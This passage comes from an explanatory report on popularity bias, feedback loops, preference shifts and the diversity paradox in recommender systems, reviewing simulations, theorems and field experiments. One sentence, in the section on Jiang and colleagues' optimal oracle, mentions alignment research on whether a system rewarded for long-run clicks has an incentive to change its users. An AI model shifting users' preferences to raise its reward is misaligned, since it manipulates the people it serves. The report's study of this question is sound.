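A popular film has a large and varied audience, whose average is close to the average of all users. Training therefore pulls the vectors of popular films many times in much the same direction, while it pulls a niche film's vector only a few times, in a direction of its own. Popular films end up with large vectors that point towards the average user, so they score well with almost everybody. In the neural recommender LightGCN, trained on the film ratings in MovieLens 1M, the size of a film's vector along this shared direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity.

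Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the finished scores. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a table of scores as a sum of layers:

$$\hat{Y} = \sigma_1 p_1 q_1^{T} + \sigma_2 p_2 q_2^{T} + \dots$$

Each layer combines one pattern across users, $p_k$, with one pattern across items, $q_k$. Its strength is the singular value $\sigma_k$, and the strongest layer comes first. In three models and three datasets, the first layer's item pattern was almost proportional to the items' popularity, with a cosine similarity consistently above 0.98 (1 would be exact proportionality).

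The same thing happens in the table of three users and five films from the start of this report. Heist, Spy, Musical, Ballet and Western have 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 viewers. The first item pattern is (0.27, 0.65, 0.65, 0.27, 0), and its cosine similarity with the viewer counts is 0.997. If a matrix factorization model fits the whole table by squared error, without a penalty, then a model with one number per vector reproduces only the first layer, and a model with two numbers reproduces the first two. Ana, who has watched Heist and Spy, gets these scores:

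| | Heist | Spy | Musical | Ballet | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per vector | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two numbers per vector | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| The log | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one number, the model gives everyone the same ranking of the films, by popularity, so it puts Musical, which Ana has not seen, above Heist, which she has. The second layer separates thrillers from musicals and ballet and corrects the order.

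Real systems use vectors with far more than two numbers, but far fewer than they would need to reproduce every layer. Engineers keep vectors short to save memory and avoid fitting noise. Lin and colleagues found that shorter vectors led to more recommendations of popular items. Training has a similar effect, because the first layer grows fastest and many of the others are well short of their final strength when training stops. Popularity bias was worst early in training and then declined, but it remained pronounced at the end.

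Lin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how closely the first layer must match popularity, assuming that popularity follows a power law. The simplest version of the proof requires the second most popular item to have less than a quarter of the interactions of the first, a steeper drop than in most catalogues. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) removes the power-law assumption and shows that the match can be weaker for other distributions, where popularity may be spread over several of the leading layers. The evidence that one layer captures nearly all of popularity therefore comes mainly from the measured similarities.

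*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) proves a more extreme result for principal component analysis, a closely related way of compressing a table. It considers a growing service where no unpopular item ever has more than a fixed number of fans. Under the theorem's conditions, every user's predicted preference for every unpopular item goes to zero as users are added. Predictions for popular items are little better, because the method ends up predicting a user's liking for each one only from that user's own record of it, not from other people's.

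### Twenty rounds on MovieLens

These mechanisms explain why a recommender trained once favours popular items. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when the recommender is retrained on the results. The study started from real ratings, whereas Chaney and colleagues used invented users. Its data came from MovieLens 1M, in which 6,040 people gave about a million ratings to 3,706 films.

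In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings and produced a list of films for every user. They then simulated which of the listed films the user would take, with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha \times \text{rank}}$. Because α was negative, films near the top were more likely to be taken. They added each chosen film to the user's profile with an estimated rating. They ran the simulation with three algorithms: BPR; UserKNN, which relies on the ratings of similar users; and one that recommended the most popular films the user had not yet seen.

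The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the 20 rounds with all three algorithms, most steeply with BPR. Catalogue coverage, the share of films that appeared in at least one user's list, fell. It fell most with BPR, which had started with fairly high coverage.

The fall in coverage is the more convincing of the two results. Profiles only grow in this simulation, so no film can lose ratings. If popularity means the number of ratings, even random recommendations would have raised the average, and the study did not include a random recommender for comparison.

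### Must popularity rise every round?

Mansoury and colleagues also give a short mathematical argument that the bias grows. Let $|D|$ be the number of ratings in the data and $\bar{P}_D$ the average popularity of the films rated, counting a film once for each rating. Suppose the recommended films are more popular than that by an amount θ:

$$\bar{P}_R = \bar{P}_D + \theta$$

Users then add *K* of the recommended films to their profiles. If those films are as popular, on average, as everything recommended, the new average is

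$$\bar{P}_{D}' = \frac{|D|\,\bar{P}_D + K(\bar{P}_D + \theta)}{|D| + K} = \bar{P}_D + \frac{K\theta}{|D| + K}$$

The average popularity in the data therefore rises by $K\theta/(|D|+K)$ per round. MovieLens 1M has 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 users, so if each user adds one film, the average rises by 0.6% of θ. If the average popularity is 1,000 in the data and 1,200 in the recommendations, θ is 200 and the data's average rises to 1,001.2.

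From this, Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the popularity of the *recommended* films must also rise every round. That does not follow, because θ can change when the recommender retrains. If θ′ is its value in the next round, the change in recommended popularity is

$$\bar{P}_R' - \bar{P}_R = \frac{K\theta}{|D|+K} + (\theta' - \theta)$$

This is positive only if θ shrinks by less than the data's average grows. In the example, θ′ has to stay above 198.8. If it fell to 190, the average popularity of the recommended films would drop from 1,200 to 1,191.2, even though the average in the data had gone up. The dissertation that followed, Mansoury (2021), *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, repeats the argument with the same gap. The simulations suggest that θ did not shrink fast enough to stop the rise with these three algorithms, but the formula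 does not guarantee the same result for others.

The formula also leaves out films that people find for themselves. If users chose as many films independently as they took from the recommender, and those films were 200 *less* popular than average, the two effects would cancel and the data's average would stay at 1,000.

There is good evidence that engineers can reduce θ. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix's engineers released. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular titles and towards moderately popular ones. Total viewing rose, but the least popular titles hardly gained.

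The researchers, all Netflix employees, explain this with a model in which the recommender looks for each user's best title and recommends a hit when it can't find one. Better algorithms need less data to identify a match, but they do little for hits, which already reach the people who want them, or for the most obscure titles, which still have too little data and too few potential fans. The experiment compares older algorithms with newer ones, so it does not measure how retraining affects a fixed algorithm, but it shows that popularity bias can fall on a service that has learned from its own recommendations for many years.

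### Users outside the majority

Mansoury and colleagues used the gender data in MovieLens 1M to study whether the loop favours men's or women's tastes. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. For each gender, the researchers calculated the share of ratings that went to each of 18 genres and tracked how those shares changed.

Men's and women's profiles became much more alike with all three algorithms. Women's profiles moved towards the initial average of the whole population, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also changed more than men's. Mansoury and colleagues suggest that this is because men supplied most of the ratings, so the films they had rated were more likely to be recommended and then added to women's profiles.

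The women's recorded tastes changed but their actual tastes did not, as Mansoury and colleagues point out. This distinction is especially important because the simulated users choose films by rank alone, regardless of their own tastes. If action films top the list, a woman who has only ever rated romances will probably choose an action film, and the log will record that choice as evidence of her taste. A real user might scroll past it. Mansoury later listed this as a limitation of the simulation. The result shows how far a log could drift if people took whatever was put in front of them. The drift could still harm real users, because the next recommender would learn from a profile that no longer described them.

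Some of the difference between the groups may also come from profile length. The women had rated about 144 films each and the men about 174. Twenty added films would make up 12% of the average woman's profile and 10% of the average man's, so the same recommendations would change the women's profiles more. Comparing men and women with equally long profiles would show how much of the effect depends on belonging to the smaller group.

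Nobody leaves the service in this simulation. In practice, people who get poor recommendations may stop coming, and the recommender then has even less data about users like them. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models this process with a majority group and a niche group. The recommender must infer each user's group from the user's features. Users visit more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The recommender retrains quickly, while visiting habits change slowly.

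When the two groups' typical features point in broadly similar directions, there is a threshold for the majority's share of users above which the system moves towards losing the niche group:

$$p^* = \frac{\alpha_{n}\, N}{\alpha_{m}\, S + \alpha_{n}\, N}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_n$ are the rates at which majority and niche users visit, *S* measures how similar the groups' typical features are, and *N* measures how strong the niche group's features are. If both groups visit at the full rate of 1, with *N* = 1 and *S* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%. If niche users then visit half as often, the threshold drops to 50%, so the first departures make further ones more likely. This example holds everything else fixed, although in the full model *S* and *N* also shift as visiting rates change. When the groups' features point in opposing directions, both groups stay because the recommender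 can easily tell them apart.

The six researchers, two of whom work at Amazon Music, fitted the model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Users with niche tastes left the service disproportionately, which is consistent with the model, though they may also have left for other reasons. The paper uses "popularity bias" to mean the neglect of a minority of users, whereas most of the literature means the neglect of unpopular items. The two often occur together, but a service could recommend only hits without losing any users if everyone liked those hits.

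### When popularity is worth following

Popularity is often useful information. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that bestseller lists are common outside recommender systems and few people object to them. When a service knows nothing about a new user, popular items are a sensible first recommendation. A few familiar titles can also help people trust the rest of a list.

How much an item's popularity reveals about its quality depends on how many people had a chance to reject it. A film offered to 10,000 people and watched by 1,000 is more popular than one offered to 100 and watched by 20, but only 10% of the people offered the first film watched it, compared with 20% for the second. Pandey, Roy and colleagues made a similar point about the web in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*: popularity reveals very little about the quality of new pages, because hardly anyone has visited them yet. They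 proposed adding some randomness to search rankings to help people discover new pages. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests a related approach for recommenders, which is to offer more variety when a user's preferences are uncertain.

Popularity can also measure the wrong thing. Klimashevskaia and colleagues give the examples of false or divisive posts on social media, which attract a lot of interaction, and fake accounts that inflate the numbers. They propose using the term "popularity bias" only when a focus on popular items limits a system's value or harms someone. This standard is sensible but harder to apply, because the harm depends on the service and cannot be calculated from a log.

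### Measuring and reducing the bias

Most studies use simpler measures, such as the average popularity of recommended items or the share of the catalogue that gets recommended. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) objects that researchers often compare such measures without saying which idea of popularity bias each one captures. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose hits make up 80% of one user's viewing and 20% of another's, and the service recommends each a list that is half hits. On average, the recommendations match past viewing exactly, so a measure averaged across the service shows no bias. Comparing each user's list with that user's own history shows a gap of 30 percentage points for both.

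Researchers can try to reduce popularity bias by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished recommendation lists. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that changes to training were the most common approach. Chen and colleagues warn that adding a penalty for favouring popular items is simple but may reduce accuracy. They also note that methods based on causal models need assumptions about how the data arose.

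Lin and colleagues tested a penalty on the strength of the first layer of the score table, which matches popularity. The most informative tests used two datasets, Yahoo!R3 and Coat, that include ratings of randomly chosen items, so popular items had no advantage in exposure. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.667 to 0.679 on Yahoo!R3 and from 0.555 to 0.587 on Coat. These modest gains show that reducing popularity bias can improve predictions. In a separate test, accuracy rose and then fell as the penalty increased. Lin and colleagues conclude that popularity carries some real information about appeal, and that designers should stop models from amplifying it without trying to remove it altogether.

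Almost all of this evidence comes from offline experiments on a single round of training. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that many papers cite the "rich get richer" effect as motivation but do not test whether their method slows it. By the formula above, halving θ would halve the per-round growth of average popularity in the data. For this reason, Mansoury and colleagues expected methods that reduce popularity bias to slow its growth, but they left the experiment to future work.

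## Models in which recommendations change what users want

The simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues gave users fixed tastes, but real tastes change. Someone who watches a heist film every night for a month may come to love the genre or get sick of it. Either would be a preference shift, a change in what a user wants rather than in what the user does or in the system's record of it. A model of preference shifts has to specify how a recommendation changes what a person wants, and its conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

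*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) represents a user's interest in item *a* at step *t* by a number, $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can also be a whole category, such as heist films. In the simulated version, interest usually rises after a click and falls when the user sees the item without clicking. The model has only one user, and interest in one item does not affect interest in another.

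### Separating the echo chamber from the filter bubble

Jiang and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An echo chamber is a change in the user, in which repeated exposure to similar content reinforces their interests or opinions, while a filter bubble forms when the system's selection narrows what the user sees. To study echo chambers alone, they consider a service that shows the same item forever. The system then has nothing to select, so how the user's interest changes depends only on how the user reacts.

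Either effect can occur without the other. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, users' interests drifted even under a random recommender, which creates no filter bubble. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulated the opposite case. Its users accepted every film the system recommended and gave it the rating the system had predicted, so their wants played no part. The diversity of the recommended films, measured as the average distance between them using 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "scenic", fell from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 by the tenth round. Noordeh and colleagues call the result an echo chamber, but by the definitions above it is a filter bubble.

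### When interest runs away

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest *weakly degenerate* if its distance from the starting point exceeds every limit at some time, even if it later comes back:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

It is *strongly degenerate* if it passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

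Both must happen with probability 1. The simplest case has one item, no randomness and a linear rule:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu_t = \left(\mu_0 + \tfrac{b}{k}\right)(1+k)^t - \tfrac{b}{k}$$

Here *k* is the growth rate and *b* is a constant push. A starting interest of 0.2 can then develop in very different ways.

| *k* | *b* | Interest after 60 exposures | In the long run |
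|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.7 | Grows without limit |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | Settles at 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.96 | Settles at 1 |

In the first row, the calculation is $0.2 \times 1.05^{60} \approx 3.7$. A user who started at −0.2 would reach −3.7, so a mild dislike would become a strong one. In general, when *k* is positive, interest moves away from −*b*/*k* without limit unless it starts there. It settles at −*b*/*k* when *k* is between −2 and 0, and swings ever more widely when *k* is below −2.

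In the two main theorems, interest follows $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is random. The probability that interest does not rise from level $\mu$ is $F(\mu, 0)$.

**Theorem 1 (weak degeneracy).** Suppose there is a level $\mu_\circ$ such that interest has some chance of rising when it is at or above that level ($F(\mu,0) < 1$ for all $\mu \ge \mu_\circ$) and some chance of not rising when it is at or below it ($F(\mu,0) > 0$ for all $\mu \le \mu_\circ$). If *F* is also continuous at $(\mu, 0)$ for every $\mu$, then $\limsup |\mu_t| = \infty$ with probability 1.

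The proof shows that a long enough run of moves in one direction will take a user's interest outside any limited range, wherever in the range it starts. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive value, so it will happen eventually.

**Theorem 2 (strong degeneracy).** Suppose also that no single step is larger than some constant *c*, and that the average step $\bar f(\mu)$ is above some ε > 0 when interest is high enough and below −ε when interest is low enough. Then $\mu_t \to \infty$ or $\mu_t \to -\infty$ with probability 1.

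Weak degeneracy covers more than most people would call an echo chamber. Suppose a user's interest halves at every step, and random events then move it up or down by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The interest keeps returning towards zero, and in the long run it is more than 10 away from zero in fewer than one step in $10^{17}$. Theorem 1 still applies, because an extreme value will eventually occur. Theorem 2 rules out such cases, but only by assuming that a sufficiently interested user becomes more interested, on average, by at least a fixed amount at each step, and endless growth follows almost directly from that assumption.

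### Five recommenders and one drifting user

In the simulation, the recommender shows a user five items from a catalogue of 100 at each step. The user clicks on each with probability $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where μ is the user's interest in the item. This probability is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. Interest in the item then rises by δ after a click and falls by δ otherwise. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and a starting interest between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps and averaged the results of 30 runs. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest degeneration, measured by $\lVert\mu_t - \mu_0\rVert / t$.

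| Recommender | Items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from the rates that past clicks make plausible |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
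| Random | Any five |

Under every recommender except the random one, the lists and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

Jiang and colleagues state that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to infinity in this simulation. That holds only for items with positive δ, about half the catalogue. The average change in interest each time the user sees an item is $\delta(2\phi(\mu) - 1)$. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest and the average change is always towards zero, as with a song that a listener tires of. The narrowing probably still occurs despite this error, because a recommender that follows interest or clicks will drop such items as the user tires of them.

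A more accurate recommender can narrow a user's interests faster because it shows the items the user is most likely to click on. Each click raises the user's interest in that item, so the recommender keeps showing it. Interest in any one item grows more slowly when a less accurate recommender spreads its recommendations over more items.

However, adding a little noise to the oracle's rankings sped up degeneration. Suppose item A starts at an interest of 0.9 with a δ of 0.002, and item B starts at 0.5 with a δ of 0.009. The oracle keeps showing A and may never show B. Noise sometimes puts B on the list. Interest in B then rises by about 0.0022 per showing, compared with 0.0008 for A, so B can overtake A and then grow much faster. With more noise, the oracle spread its recommendations widely and degeneration slowed again.

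The optimal oracle does not depend on such luck, because it ranks items by δ from the start. Jiang and colleagues write that it also maximizes clicks in the long run, although their graphs show that it reduces interest in some items. Alignment researchers later asked whether a system rewarded for long-run clicks would have an incentive to change its users.

A growing catalogue can stop degeneration by limiting how often the user sees each item. Under random recommendations, an item from the original catalogue of 100 would appear about 500 times in 10,000 steps if the catalogue stayed fixed. If the catalogue gained five new items at every step, it would appear only about six times. If the catalogue grew more slowly, in proportion to the square root of time, the item would appear about 130 times. Jiang and colleagues report that this slower growth stopped degeneration under random recommendations,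 but the number of appearances would still be rising at the end of the run, so the growth may only have delayed degeneration.

New items help only if the recommender shows them. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested, while Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only when the catalogue grew in proportion to time. Enlarging a fixed catalogue made both oracles degenerate faster, since a larger catalogue is likely to contain items with a larger δ.

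### Preference amplification in matrix factorization

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard criticized this model for treating items as independent, since collaborative filtering relies on the links between them. They therefore built their model on matrix factorization. The system recommends each item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where *s* is the item's predicted score, so when β is high it nearly always picks the highest-scoring items. It then adjusts the user's vector to fit the user's response.

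The system predicts that the user will like an item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true probability is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a positive score, α is $1 - \sigma(s)$. At a score of 0.7 with γ = 0.5, the system predicts 67% and the truth is 83%. The system gets more positive responses than it predicted and raises the score, and the true probability then moves up again. The gap is largest for moderate scores. At a score of 3, it is only about 0.002 percentage points, because a user with a firm opinion has little left to change.

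Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector gets longer with every expected update if it does not start at zero and the items' vectors vary in every dimension. The system therefore never settles at a stable point. Preferences might still have a limit, because a quantity can increase forever and stay below a ceiling, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of growth as an open question.

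They also state that every item's score moves away from zero if the items' features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, but this is false for some such catalogues. Four items with the vectors (0, 0.942), (0.3, 0.3), (0.6, −0.15) and (0.742, 0) meet the condition. For a user with the vector (1, 0.01) and β = 2, the first item's score falls at the next update, because the system recommends the third item more often than the second and the user's positive responses to the third item lower the second number in the user's vector.

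The simulations still support amplification as a general tendency under these assumptions. They used 100,000 invented items, as well as film and song ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo. In each case, the average probability of liking an item moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. In another run, a small share of the items represented objectionable content that the simulated users were inclined to like. The system recommended more and more of this content, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue.

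Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that this model may get the causal relationship wrong, because it lets estimated preferences directly affect true ones. A person's preferences should depend on what they have seen, not on the system's estimate of them. If engineers reset the user's vector to zero, the formula would immediately give the user a 50% chance of liking any given item.

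This also weakens the evidence for one of the remedies that Kalimeris and colleagues propose, making the system learn more slowly from each response. Slower learning did slow the amplification in their simulations, but the simulated user's wants follow the system's estimate of them, so slowing changes in the estimate was bound to slow changes in the wants too. If real users' wants drift on their own, a slow-learning system would have an outdated estimate of them.

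The researchers tested a different remedy on Facebook's video recommender. For users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups. Treated users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the service had been showing these users too many such videos, but the experiment did not measure whether the videos had changed what they wanted. The same result could occur if their tastes had never changed, or if they had become bored.

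### Limits on how far preferences move

Curmei and colleagues also object to the model of Jiang and colleagues, arguing that nobody develops unbounded interest in one kind of content. Jiang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by showing that their results also apply to bounded measures of interest, if degeneracy then means approaching the bound. In their simulation, a user with an interest of 5 already clicks 99.3% of the time, so growth from 5 to 50 barely changes the user's behavior. But the model still predicts that people will eventually click on some items almost every time they see them.

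A bound does not prevent narrowing. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, keep the user's preference vector *p* at a length of 1 and change only its direction. After the user sees an item with vector *q*, the new direction is that of

$$p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q$$

A user's preferences move towards a recommended item they like and away from one they dislike. With η = 0.05 and a starting affinity $p \cdot q$ of 0.2, the affinity reaches 0.97 after 60 exposures to the same item, close to the maximum of 1. The linear model above reached 3.7 with the same starting affinity and rate. Affinity can grow without limit only in the linear model, but in both models the user becomes strongly attached to one item. Dean and Morgenstern also show that a recommender can keep preferences nearly constant by mixing items whose effects cancel out, if the catalogue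 is varied enough.

Reinforcement has less effect if something draws people back to their original tastes. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a paper with two authors from the Facebook study, include such a pull:

$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_0 + \alpha v_t + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,u_t$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's original profile and $v_t$ is the item the user has just chosen. The α and β here are unrelated to those above. With the paper's values for harmless items, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the profile of a user who chose the same item every time would settle 77% of the way from the original profile to that item.

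Even this bounded drift changed what the recommender should do. Chee and colleagues simulated users and films with profiles fitted to MovieLens, and treated films with a "severe" parental rating as harmful. The recommender never showed harmful films, but users could find them elsewhere. For action films, users chose a harmful film 7.1% of the time when the recommender assumed fixed tastes. When it allowed for drift, they did so 5.5% of the time and accepted slightly more of its recommendations.

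*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their original opinions. If everyone else is passive, these users can limit the drift in their opinions better by varying how often they ignore recommendations than by ignoring them at a fixed rate.

### Satiation and boredom

If people tire of what they have just had, a recommender that always picks the best next item can *increase* variety. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level *s* that builds up with use and fades with rest. Leaving out random noise, the level and the resulting enjoyment are

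$$s_{t} = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{enjoyment} = b - \lambda s_t$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the user had the item at the previous step and 0 if not, *b* is the enjoyment of a fresh item, and γ is the share of satiation that remains from one step to the next. Suppose a listener has two equally good songs, with *b* = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5.

| Enjoyment at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
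|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same song every time | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Alternating songs | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 2 |

A greedy recommender would alternate between items. Liu and colleagues prove that when all items are identical in these respects, the greedy choice cycles through them and gives the highest possible total enjoyment. When items differ, resting a favourite for longer can increase total enjoyment. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) shows a related result in economic theory, that periodic consumption is optimal if an activity becomes less rewarding the more often someone does it.

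The oracle of Jiang and colleagues is also greedy, since it shows whatever interests the user most. The same strategy produces narrow lists if exposure strengthens interest and varied lists if exposure causes satiation. But satiation in this model doesn't change preferences permanently, because the enjoyment of a fresh song, *b*, is fixed. After a long enough rest, the listener will like the song as much as before.

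Diminishing returns and reinforcement can both operate in one person. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) models short-video use with one term for diminishing returns from watching more now and another for reinforcement by past watching. It estimates the strength of each from data instead of assuming that one dominates.

### Evidence on real preferences

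Psychologists have found that exposure to something can make people like it more or less. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people rated the proportions of a fictitious product 0.2 points more attractive, on a seven-point scale, for each additional time they saw it. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In another experiment, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. These studies were short and measured what people said they liked, so they give little indication of how months of recommendations would change preferences.

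On a real service, a lasting change in behaviour does not show that users' preferences have shifted, because the recommender may have changed instead. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in 2022. The platform raised the late-night ranking of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The main analysis covered 200,000 users, half of them in the treated group.

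Luo and colleagues argue that the users' wants had not changed. In their account, some users already liked celebrity content, but the recommender had rarely shown it to them and so could not learn this. Their responses to the clips revealed the interest, and the recommender adjusted. As evidence, the researchers report that the categories most closely associated with celebrity content gained the most in recommendations. Users also played a larger share of the videos recommended to them, but this increase was spread over nearly all categories and did not follow the same pattern. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change significantly.

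This makes a change in the recommender likely, but does not rule out a change in the users. The broad rise in plays could mean the recommender was choosing better videos within each category, as the researchers suggest, or that users had become keener on the service. The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds. The campaign raised the share of users who received a reminder from 2% to 18%. If the reminders caused the whole effect, each additional person reached would account for extra late-night use equal to about 90% of the average user's total.

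A cleaner test would change what people see for a while and then give everyone the same recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment that could serve as the first stage. It had eight groups of about a million users each, and each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. If researchers then showed all the groups identical lists, without retraining the recommender on their separate histories, any remaining difference in what they chose would have to come from the users.

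## Individual variety, collective variety and the evidence on filter bubbles

People often report that a streaming service has led them to films or songs they would never have found alone. They can be right even if the service's users, as a group, now watch fewer different films than before. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) give an example with four users and four items in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, restated here with films.

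| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | Heist | Spy | Musical | Ballet |
| With recommendations | Heist, Spy | Heist, Spy | Heist, Spy | Heist, Spy |

Each user now watches two films instead of one, but the group as a whole watches two instead of four. The average Jaccard index rises from 0 to 1, and the Gini coefficient over the four films rises from 0 to 0.5. Researchers call this combination of more individual variety and less collective variety the diversity paradox.

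The opposite can also happen. If all four users start with Heist and Spy, and each then settles on a film that none of the others watch, every user's viewing narrows while the group's widens. Experiments on real services have found evidence for both patterns.

### How recommendations concentrate sales

The best-known model of the paradox comes from Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year. They begin with a market of two products, W and B. Without recommendations, each customer buys W with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. The probability that the next customer buys W is therefore

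$$P(W) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if W has sold more} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if B has sold more} \end{cases}$$

and the shop tosses a coin if sales are equal. Suppose *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5. While W leads, customers buy it 85% of the time, which tends to keep it in the lead. While B leads, they buy W only 35% of the time. W's market share eventually settles at one of these two values, depending on which product sells better early on. It reaches 85% in about 73% of markets and 35% in the rest, so the product that fewer people prefer wins more than a quarter of the time.

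With two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance between W's share and one half. It would be 0.20 without recommendations and averages about 0.30 with them. Concentration rises on average, even though it falls in the markets where B wins.

All customers in this model have the same preferences, so it cannot show what happens to individual variety. To study that, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map. Customers prefer nearby products but know about only some of the 50, mainly mainstream products near the centre and a few in their own neighbourhood. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Customers can also buy the same product again or buy nothing.

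The researchers compared two forms of collaborative filtering. The standard one finds the customers with the most similar purchases and recommends the product that this group has bought most. The other divides the group's purchases of each product by that product's total sales, which favours less obvious choices. These are the averages over 1,000 simulated markets:

| | No recommendations | Standard | Popularity discounted |
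|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each customer knows | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Only the recommender that discounts popularity produces the paradox in purchases. With the standard recommender, customers learn about more products but buy a narrower range. Even where the paradox occurs, it is weak, since the Gini coefficient rises by only 0.02 on average and falls in 16% of the simulated markets.

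The results depend on how persuasive recommendations are. When recommendations only made customers aware of products, the standard recommender raised the Gini coefficient by about 1.4%, and the other recommender lowered it by about the same amount. The results also depend on what the recommender replaces. Fleder and Hosanagar repeated the simulation with customers who had previously seen a list of the five best-selling products.

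| Before the recommender | Gini before | Gini with standard | Gini with popularity discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Best-seller list | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The same recommender makes sales more concentrated in a shop that previously had no recommendations, but less concentrated in one that had a best-seller list. A claim that recommenders reduce collective variety is therefore incomplete unless it states what they are being compared with.

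### A retail experiment

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction on the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to three groups. About 137,000 saw a panel of products that people had bought with the one on the page, about 125,000 saw a panel of products that people had viewed with it, and the other 876,000 or so saw no panel.

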